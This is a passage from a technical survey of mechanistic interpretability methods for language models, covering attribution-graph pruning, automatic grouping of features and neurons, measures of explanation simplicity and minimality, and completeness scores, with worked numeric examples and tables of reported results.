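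They also call the choice of 0.8 and 0.98 arbitrary. They picked the values by hand to get graphs of a manageable size, and the choice greatly affects that size. On one acronym prompt, the graph had 27 nodes with a node threshold of 0.7 and 236 with 0.95. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graphs with nine combinations of thresholds, some strict on nodes and lenient on edges and others the reverse. On average, the graphs from two combinations shared only about a third of their combined edges. Parekh suggests reporting the edges that survive every combination. This excludes edges that appear only because of one setting, but it would not have kept *a*, because the four weak units have the lowest scores and are pruned first at any threshold.

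### What absolute values hide

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, so units that suppress the output stay in the ranking. But a high score no longer means that a unit changes the output.

Suppose the output receives +1.0 from unit p, +0.5 from unit q and −0.5 from unit r, and that q and r both get all their input from unit s. The two routes from s cancel, so removing s would leave the output at 1.0. But the absolute weights total 2.0, which gives p a share of 0.50 and q and r 0.25 each. The influence of s is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, the same as p's, although p supplies the whole net output.

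Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero. In this example, s would score 0.33 and r would score zero, so the graph would show s supporting the output but omit the route by which s suppresses it. Neither version gives the correct net effect of zero. A reader can still see the cancellation in the signs of the original edges if pruning keeps both routes. Influence is best understood as measuring how much a unit takes part in the computation. It predicts the effects of ablation better than direct edges to the output do, but a unit like s needs a separate test.

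### Supernodes

Merging the four weak units before pruning would solve the problem in the example. As one node they have an influence of 0.60, the same as *a* and x3. These three nodes have 69 per cent of the total influence, and adding h5 would make it 85 per cent, so the cut at 0.8 falls just before h5. This leaves the chain from x3 through *a* and the merged node to the output. It has three edges, like the graph without merging, but carries 60 per cent of the output instead of 40 per cent.

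Ameisen and colleagues call such a group a supernode. In their graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers treat them as one because only the word's initial D matters on this prompt and all three features promote the same later units. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later units in the same direction. A member may also have other roles, as in their "Michael Jordan" group, which includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

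Dictionaries seem to create much of the need for grouping. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all of them. Features also seemed to become more specific as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary could therefore make pruning riskier, because it spreads the same role over more units, each with less influence.

The weight of an edge from supernode S to supernode T is

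weight(S → T) = Σᵢ fᵢ (Σⱼ A′ᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ fᵢ

where i runs over the units in T, j runs over the units in S, A′ᵢⱼ is the normalised weight of the edge from j to i, and fᵢ is the share of unit i's input that comes from outside T. Suppose T has two units. The first gets 0.8 of its input from S and the rest from other groups, so its f is 1. The second gets 0.9 of its input from the first and 0.1 from S, so its f is 0.1. The edge weight is (1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.74. A plain average would be 0.45, and would make S look less important merely because one member of T passes information to another.

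The influence scores of h1 to h4 in the example could safely be added because none of these units feeds another. If a supernode contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each passing on the same 0.3 of the output, the sum would be 2.1, although it counts the same 0.3 seven times. Recalculating influence on the merged graph is safer, but merging can create loops. If a group contains an early unit and a late unit, and a unit outside the group lies between them, the group both feeds that unit and receives from it.

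Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph before grouping its units, so weak members of a group may be removed before anyone looks for them. They presumably prune first because grouping takes so much work. They grouped units by hand after finding that clustering by decoder vectors or by the graph's edges did not produce all the groups they needed. According to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), annotating a full graph takes one to two hours.

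Grouping can also remove steps from an explanation. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that represents "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", but at first they thought it represented "the sum ends in 5". The first kind of feature feeds the second, so grouping them would delete a step of the calculation. They caught the mistake because they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Vaguer groups such as "harmful request" have no complete list of cases to check, and the researchers suspect that these groups combine units with different roles at different depths.

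### Automatic grouping in ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate both the grouping and the labelling. They start from neuron graphs made with RelP and keep every neuron that contributes more than 0.5 per cent of the combined value of the top five logits. For each neuron and prompt they then calculate an attribution profile, which consists of two lists:

- how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation;
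- how much the neuron contributed to each of the likely output tokens.

Researchers usually interpret a unit by looking at the texts that activate it strongly and the tokens it promotes directly. Arora and colleagues argue that this misses effects at a distance. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In the lowest layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

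To compare two neurons on a prompt, they calculate p, the cosine similarity of the neurons' input lists, and q, the cosine similarity of their output lists. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. They replace negative values with zero, take the harmonic mean, 2pq / (p + q), and average it over the prompts on which both neurons appear.

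Using the harmonic mean keeps neurons with opposite effects in separate groups. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" (p = 0.9), but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it (q = −0.8). The harmonic mean of p and q is zero. An ordinary mean, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, would be 0.53, which might put the neurons in the same group. Ablating that group would remove two opposing effects at once, so the output might hardly change even though both neurons mattered.

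The final step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as a network and divides it where the links are weak. The researcher chooses the number of groups. Arora and colleagues compared several versions on questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and the table shows some results for 64 groups. Size variation is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. Cohesion is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when units resemble their own group more than other groups. The last column is the share of pairs within a group that have opposite effects on every output token.

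| Method | Size variation | Cohesion | Opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised clustering (ADAG) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised clustering | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary mean, unnormalised clustering | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the raw profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering on the raw profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

ADAG's method clearly does best at separating opposite effects, as expected, since its similarity measure was built for that purpose. But a cohesion of 0.19 is low, and it falls to 0.07 with 16 groups. The neurons don't seem to fall into sharply distinct groups, so the boundaries depend partly on the method and the number of groups.

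### Testing ADAG's labels

To label a group, one language model writes a description and another uses only that description to predict the group's attribution scores. The correlation between predicted and actual scores measures how good the description is. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, the average correlation for the input side was 0.77 for the model's descriptions and 0.78 for a human expert's. For the output side, it was 0.81 for the model's and 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison favours the model because Arora and colleagues took the best of its 20 attempts, chosen by the same score.

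They then ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions, with 64 groups, and ablated each group in turn. For Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Ablating the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent, and ablating the same group on a question about California made "California" the top answer. Ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7 per cent. Most of the other groups had little effect. These results agree with the two-step explanation people had found by hand, in which the model first recalls the state and then its capital.

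ADAG also ran on a larger model, Qwen3 32B. Ablating the group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 per cent to 2.6 per cent. But ablating the group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" cut it to 1.0 per cent, so this second label is much too narrow for what the group does.

In a harder test, Arora and colleagues used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. A user in a hurry complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and asks about five leftover pills, and the model may recommend taking all five. They traced about 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and zeroed or doubled each group's activations. Without these interventions, 28 per cent of the answers were harmful.

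| Label | Neurons | Harmful answers at zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

Of the five groups, the top two behave as their labels and attributions suggest, and they point to "pills" and "ridiculous" as the words in the prompt that matter. This is a useful result for 36 neurons, though zeroing the safety group also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 per cent. The labels of the other three groups are much less reliable. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what the names imply. Arora and colleagues think the "urgent medication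 reminders" group is responsible for following instructions in general.

Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 addition problems and sorted the units into 256 groups, with labels such as "sums near 42". On 18 + 24, neither zeroing nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer. That could mean the model adds in several ways in parallel, as other studies have found, or that the clustering split one role among several groups.

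### Grouping by description or by response

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method that ignores the edges. A language model describes each feature from texts that activate it and sorts the 50 most influential features into groups. It then assigns the rest in batches and merges or removes groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

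The groups also did well on a test of coherence, in which another model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It picked the right one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for groups of similar size made by people. But coherence was a poor guide to whether the groups explained anything. On addition problems the score was 87 per cent, yet only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most named a digit or symbol in the prompt. Grouping by description also worked less well with neurons. On the capitals questions, it could place only 22 per cent of them, compared with 60 per cent of transcoder features. ADAG's profiles may suit neurons better because they record only what a neuron does on the prompts under study.

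*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by their responses to four or five related prompts. One feature seemed to respond to "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". On the other prompts, it was most active on whichever small word came just before "capital", so the method's fixed rules labelled it "Say (capital)". For the Dallas graph, these rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. A hand-made version of the graph has 21 features in five groups.

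They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. For each of the other 49 states, they suppressed that state's groups, amplified the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the answer became "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the hand-made ones, and none with random features. Amplifying the features with the most influence, regardless of their role, worked for at most 6 states, even with about 100 features at a time. Knowing what a unit represents was therefore far more useful for changing the answer than knowing its influence score, and 21 well-chosen features did almost as well as hundreds.

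The success rates are best cases, because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair and counted a success if any of them worked. They ran a similar search for the random features. The automatic groups succeeded 73 per cent of the time over all pairs of states, but only 19 per cent of the time for questions about who painted a picture.

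## What makes one explanation simpler than another

The methods so far all aim for a short explanation, but they measure length differently. Arora and colleagues' Dallas trace, for example, could be counted as 257 neurons, as the 23 they picked out as meaningful, or as six groups. Other measures count the steps from input to output, the bits needed to write the explanation down, or the computation needed to prove something with its help.

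### Counting units, steps and groups

The most common measure of simplicity is the number of units or edges. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes it as a convention in the field that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. This is reasonable when comparing circuits made of the same kind of unit in the same model, but not when the kinds differ. In GPT-2 small, an attention head has about 197,000 weights and an MLP neuron about 1,500, so the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit contain as many weights as about 3,300 neurons. An explanation that lists ten of the 3,072 neurons in an MLP layer counts as longer than one that lists the whole layer as a single node, even though it is more specific and probably easier to understand. Counting the whole network as one unit would give a one-unit circuit that is sufficient for every output but doesn't explain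 any of them.

Learned features have the opposite problem, because a larger dictionary can raise the count while making each unit easier to read.

Ameisen and colleagues also measure the average path length from the input tokens to the output, weighting each path by its strength, since short paths give a reader fewer links to interpret. In the earlier 12-edge example graph, the paths from x3 through *a* carry 0.60 of the output in three steps, and the paths from x1 and x2 carry 0.40 in two steps, so the average is 0.60 × 3 + 0.40 × 2 = 2.6. The earlier figures of 2.3 steps for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders are averages of this kind. Short paths also have fewer places where a missing feature could break the chain and hide everything before it.

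But a graph can also have short paths because it leaves out the long ones. If pruning removes *a* from the example, the average path length falls to 2.0, but the graph then accounts for only 40 per cent of the output. Average path length doesn't reflect width either, since a thousand parallel two-step routes still average two steps. And the shorter path may not be the one the model uses, as the Copenhagen features showed.

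The number of groups, or supernodes, is probably the closest measure of how much a reader has to keep in mind. It is also the easiest measure to reduce, because the researcher decides what to merge. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient for the output, because the diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. The diagrams are simpler partly because of these omissions.

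### Smallest and irreducible sets

Even when all the units are of one kind, "minimal" can mean either the smallest set of units sufficient to produce the output or any sufficient set that is irreducible, meaning that it stops being sufficient if any member is dropped. Suppose unit A is enough by itself, and B and C are enough together but not separately. The smallest sufficient set is {A}, but {B, C} is also irreducible. The set {A, B} is the same size as {B, C} but is not irreducible, since B is unnecessary.

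*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the smallest explanation and an irreducible one with a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. The smallest explanation of an outage is a power supply failure. Preventing the next outage requires knowing all the irreducible sets of failures, meaning those that would no longer bring the server down if any one failure were removed. A search that penalises size will tend to find only the power supply failure.

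Deleting units one at a time can end with the smallest sufficient set or with a larger one from which no unit can be removed. Suppose A is enough on its own, and B and C are enough only together. A search that tests A first will delete it, because B and C are enough, and will then have to keep both. A search that tests B first will delete B, then C, and end with A.

Deleting units one at a time can also stop at a set that is not irreducible. Hadad and colleagues show this with a circuit of six units and two true-or-false inputs, x₁ and x₂. The circuit's output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the six units, which is true when an odd number of them are true. Unit v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ equal x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always false. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. The table lists four definitions of a minimal circuit, from weakest to strongest, with a set that meets each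 one but not the next.

| Definition | Example | What is still unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal: removing at least one known unit breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₆ | v₆ has no effect |
| Locally minimal: removing any single unit breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ cancel, so both can go together |
| Subset-minimal (irreducible): no part of it works alone | v₂, v₄ | Nothing, but v₁ alone would be smaller |
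| Cardinally minimal: no smaller circuit works | v₁ | Nothing |

Deleting units one at a time gives an irreducible circuit if adding units to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. Suppose the search keeps a unit because the circuit fails without it. Later deletions only make the circuit smaller, so under monotonicity the final circuit must also fail without that unit, no matter which other units are removed with it.

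Real circuits can violate monotonicity. In the "Mary and John" task, for example, some heads make the correct name less likely, so adding them to a working circuit may change its answer. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds under a stricter test, in which the circuit must match the model over a continuous range of inputs and for all values the other units could take, subject to a technical condition on those values.

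A circuit may be smaller than another only because it had to pass an easier test. Hadad and colleagues looked for circuits in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. When they tested each deletion only on sampled inputs, the circuits averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19 per cent of them stayed close to the network's output for all small changes to those inputs. When they required proof that a circuit would stay close, the circuits averaged 15.8 neurons, and finding each one took ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

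One way to find the smallest circuit is to use blocking sets, which are sets of units from which every working circuit must include at least one. In the example with A, B and C, the blocking sets include {A, B} and {A, C}, since removing either pair leaves a single unit that is not enough. A belongs to both pairs, so {A} is the smallest possible circuit, and {B, C} is the other irreducible one. If a search finds only some of the blocking sets, the smallest set that includes a member of each one found still gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit, provided that the test is monotonic.

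### Minimality in the definition of a cause

Philosophers and computer scientists face a similar problem when they define the cause of a particular event. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition in 2001. The version in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) counts a set of facts as a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

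- the facts and the outcome both occurred;
- if the facts had been different, and some chosen set of other facts (possibly none) had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have occurred;
- no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Halpern illustrates the third condition with a fire caused by dropping a lit cigarette. Without the condition, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The condition rules out this combination because the sneeze is unnecessary. A cause that meets the condition has no unnecessary parts, but it need not be the smallest cause available.

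In the example with A, B and C all active, the definition gives a different answer from a search for the smallest circuit. Changing A alone does not remove the output, because B and C are still enough to produce it. The causes are {A, B} and {A, C}, the same pairs as the blocking sets, so all three units are part of some cause, whereas the smallest sufficient set contains only A. Earlier versions of the definition also let us imagine B switched off while we test A, and they count each unit as a cause by itself.

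*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same theory but defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels sufficient for the original classification when other values replace the rest of the image. The sets its method finds average between 3 and 5 per cent of the image. They are always sufficient but may not be minimal, because the method only approximates the definition.

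### The difficulty of finding minimal circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network, using MLPs with neurons as the units. Many of the circuit-finding problems it considers are NP-complete or harder, so no known algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The table shows some of the results, for circuits that must reproduce the output on one input or on every possible input.

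| Task | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | Complete for a class believed to be harder |
| Find the smallest sufficient circuit | Intractable, even approximately | Intractable, even approximately |
| Find an irreducible sufficient circuit of any size | Unknown | Unknown |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Unknown |
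| Find at most a given number of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |

Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the search is restricted to shallow networks, and accepting an approximate answer doesn't help. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out efficient methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, methods that come within any percentage of its size that the user chooses, and three kinds of probabilistic method.

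Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find by binary search. If we list all the units and delete them in order, some single deletion must break the circuit, because the full network works and the empty one does not. Repeatedly halving the list finds such a deletion in about 15 tests for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. But the guarantee is weak, because only one unit in the resulting circuit is known to be necessary, and any number of the others may be unnecessary.

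Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems. They think this partly explains why automatically discovered circuits often contain unnecessary units and why their quality varies so much between tasks.

These results apply to the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues interpret the evidence so far as suggesting they don't. For a single input, researchers can translate the NP-complete problems into a standard logic problem that has good solvers.

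Many researchers accept a locally minimal set instead. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) finds such sets in image classifiers by delta debugging, which programmers use to isolate the part of an input that crashes a program. Suppose a prediction depends on units 2 and 4 out of eight. The method first switches off units 5 to 8 together and discards them because the prediction stays the same. Switching off either half of the remaining four changes the prediction, so the method tests those units one at a time, removes 1 and then 3, and stops at {2, 4}. For M units, this takes roughly M log M tests in good cases and M² in bad ones.

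### Description length

Unlike these counts, description length can be used to decide whether an extra unit is worth including, because it measures both the size of an explanation and its inaccuracy in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state it plus the bits of surprise that remain once a reader knows it. An extra unit is worth including if it removes more bits of surprise than are needed to name it.

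Suppose the units come from a list of about a million. Naming one takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Suppose also that a reader without an explanation considers all 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely, so the output carries 17 bits of surprise. An explanation of a single output then uses more bits than it can save, even if it names only one unit.

An explanation that covers many prompts can save more bits than its description uses. If describing ten units takes 200 bits and saves 5 bits on each prompt, the explanation breaks even at 40 prompts. Leaving out the order of the units would save about 22 bits and lower the break-even point to 36 prompts. Describing the edges between the units, or what each unit represents, would raise it again.

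The number of bits depends on what the reader already knows. If the reader knew which 1,760 units were active on the prompt, naming one would take 11 bits instead of 20. But the reader would have to run the model to find that out, which would also reveal the output.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, applies a similar idea to networks in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024):

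total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, meaning the things that had to turn out a certain way without a reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which turns out to give TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is a coin toss, so the total is 256 bits. The explanation then improves in three steps:

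- **The last gate is an OR.** This costs 1 bit to state. An OR gate gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25.
- **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** The circuit has two similar halves, and the positions of the NOT gates in one half match or oppose those in the other. Stating this for 15 pairs of gate inputs costs 15 more bits. It raises the chance of TRUE to 78 per cent, and the total becomes 107.17.
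- **Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other.** This costs 7 more bits. One half is now exactly the negation of the other, so one of them must be true and the last gate always gives TRUE. The total is 23 bits, with no surprise left.

The second step saved less than a tenth of a bit, but the last step would not have worked without it. A search that scored each addition by its immediate benefit might have rejected the second step, as some of the circuit searches rejected a route that needed several units at once.

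Under ordinary description length, "always TRUE" would be an acceptable and much shorter account of the same data. It predicts the outputs perfectly but doesn't explain why this arrangement of gates produces them. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and scores explanations of why it behaves as it does.

ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. A long explanation may therefore be the right one for a network that has memorised its answers.

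### Proof length

The length of a proof reflects how much computation an explanation requires as well as how long it takes to state. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number for each increase of 1 in its value, and copies what it attends to.

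Gross and colleagues then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They measured the length of a proof mainly by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. The table shows four of their 102 proof strategies, with figures averaged over the models. The last column gives the number of free parameters that a proof leaves unexplained and that have to be filled in by examining the model.

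| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Separate the model into its paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use what the head attends to and copies | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Simplify the attention calculation further | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The first proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences and requires no understanding of how the model works. The second uses the fact that if the model is right on certain related sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. It is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. The later proofs are another 16 times shorter but lose much more accuracy, because they replace exact calculations with worst-case limits.

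Proof length avoids the main weakness of counting units, because putting a complicated component into a single box does not reduce the work of checking it. Gross and colleagues could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the weights do the copying. Among proofs that simplified the attention calculation in the same way, the proven accuracy tended to be higher for models where the simplification was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

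The method has been hard to extend beyond very small models. A proof has to allow for the worst way small errors could combine, even if they mostly cancel in practice. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

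ARC concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that errors have no special structure unless someone identifies it, just as we might expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 without being able to prove it. For the models that Gross and colleagues studied, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits did, but the estimates are not guarantees.

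Neither proof length nor description length is a good measure of simplicity when the explanation covers only a single output. The shortest proof that a model gives a certain answer to one prompt is usually a single run of the model, which can be done without explaining the answer. Both measures become useful only when the explanation has to cover a set of related prompts.

### When the network is not simple

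Simpler explanations are easier to check and less likely to fit the output by accident. Each unit, threshold or group that a researcher is free to choose gives the explanation another chance of an accidental fit. Adding a penalty, in bits, for each choice is one way to correct for this. The proofs by Gross and colleagues add some evidence that shorter arguments come with more understanding, at least in their small models.

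One objection to preferring simpler explanations is that a network need not work in a simple way. Ordinary training reduces the model's errors but does not directly penalise the number of units behind an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum, and the routes combine to give 95. When the researchers inhibited the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they inhibited the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, although the last digit of 6 + 6 would make the answer 92. An explanation with a single route would be shorter, but it would leave out how the routes combine.

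Some of the complexity follows from the architecture. A feature can only add up its inputs before its nonlinearity is applied. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore cannot go directly from the two numbers to a feature for "the sum is 5", and needs an intermediate step that responds to particular combinations. An explanation that omits this step would be too simple to describe any mechanism the model could have.

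Simplicity is therefore a good way to choose between explanations that predict the same internal effects equally well, but it is a poor reason to choose one that only reproduces the output. In the example with A, B and C, {A} is the smallest explanation and reproduces the output perfectly, but it wrongly implies that ablating A would remove the output.

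## How much completeness is lost as explanations get shorter

A shorter explanation leaves out more of the computation, but how much more depends on the measure. Two common measures are both called completeness, but a good score is close to 1 on one and close to 0 on the other.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues score an attribution graph by how much of its influence comes from tokens and features, which a reader can inspect, and how much comes from error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the two scores as

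replacement = Σₑ B(t, e)

completeness = Σᵥ wᵥ fᵥ / Σᵥ wᵥ

B is the influence matrix from the pruning method, t is the output token, and e runs over the prompt tokens. In the second formula, v runs over the output and all the features, and fᵥ is the share of v's input that does not come from error nodes. The weight wᵥ is v's influence on the output, and the output has a weight of 1.

In the 12-edge example graph, the output received 0.40 from h5 after pruning removed unit *a*, and the other 0.60 counts as error. Both inputs to h5 are tokens, so its input has no error. The replacement score is 0.40, the share of the output that we can trace back to the prompt. The completeness score is higher, at (1 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 1) / 1.40 = 0.57, because it also gives credit for explaining h5.

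A path that reaches an error node stops there, which links the two scores:

1 − completeness = (1 − replacement) / average path length

The path length is the number of steps back from the output to a token or an error node. In the example, 0.60 of the influence takes one step and 0.40 takes two, so the average path length is 1.4. Dividing 0.60 by 1.4 gives 0.43. A graph with long paths can therefore have a high completeness score even when most of its paths end at error nodes.

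This explains two results from Ameisen and colleagues. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The formula implies average paths of about 2.0 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 2.9 for the per-layer ones. The per-layer features account for a typical node almost as well, but their paths are longer, so each path has more chances to reach an error node.

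### Completeness of a circuit

For circuits, researchers ablate parts of the original model instead. The two measures that Arora and colleagues used for their neuron circuits are

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is an output score such as a logit difference, averaged over the test prompts. M is the intact model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, M∖C is the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated. Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the fully ablated one scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.6 and the rest of the model scores 0.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. If the circuit omits a backup that can do the whole job, both values can be 1, and only the second reveals the omission.

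| Measure | Question | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | How much of the output can we follow all the way back to the prompt? | 1 |
| Completeness score | How much of the input to a typical important node can we account for? | 1 |
| Faithfulness of a circuit | How much of the behaviour survives without the rest of the model? | 1 |
| Completeness of a circuit | How much of the behaviour survives without the circuit? | 0 |

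The replacement score most closely matches the aim of tracing one output back to its causes. But the first two measures describe a graph of the replacement model, so they can't show whether the original network uses the same features in the same way.

The ablation formula is a shortcut for testing completeness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* credits the idea of completeness to Wang and colleagues, who wanted the circuit and the model to behave alike under any knockout. Their circuit has 26 heads, which form about 67 million subsets, so they could test only a sample. Later researchers worried that small samples were unreliable and ablated the whole circuit once instead. Hanna and colleagues note that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, whereas one that is also complete should be relatively unique.

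A circuit can have perfect faithfulness and completeness scores and still omit active units. Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the output, while two other units add 2 and subtract 2. Ablating the other two units leaves the output at 1, and ablating the circuit leaves it at 0, so faithfulness is 1 and completeness is 0, which are the perfect values. But ablating only the unit that adds 2 would change the output to −1. Both measures either keep or ablate all the units outside the circuit together, so neither detects effects that cancel out.

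### The curve for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues took the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", and pruned it to four sizes, counting the pruned nodes as error. The last column shows how much completeness each extra node added, compared with the next smaller graph.

| Nodes | Completeness score | Gain per extra node |
|---|---|---|
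| 27 | 0.58 | |
| 55 | 0.70 | 0.0043 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
| 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

The completeness gained per added node falls about tenfold over this range, but the curve has no sharp bend that would mark an obvious place to stop. The default setting gives the graph with 55 nodes. In general, cutting the number of nodes tenfold reduces completeness by only 20 per cent.

The small graphs would score lower on the stricter measure, the replacement score. If the average path in the 27-node graph had 1.5 steps, a completeness of 0.58 would correspond to a replacement score of 0.37.

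### Better dictionaries

A better dictionary can raise the scores without adding units. In November 2026 Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs of cross-layer transcoder for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Each design selects active features differently. JumpReLU controls the number of active features only indirectly, through a training penalty. Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in every layer. Cross-Layer TopK, the new method, keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK applies one limit to all the tokens in a training batch combined, and uses fixed thresholds after training.

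| Design | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

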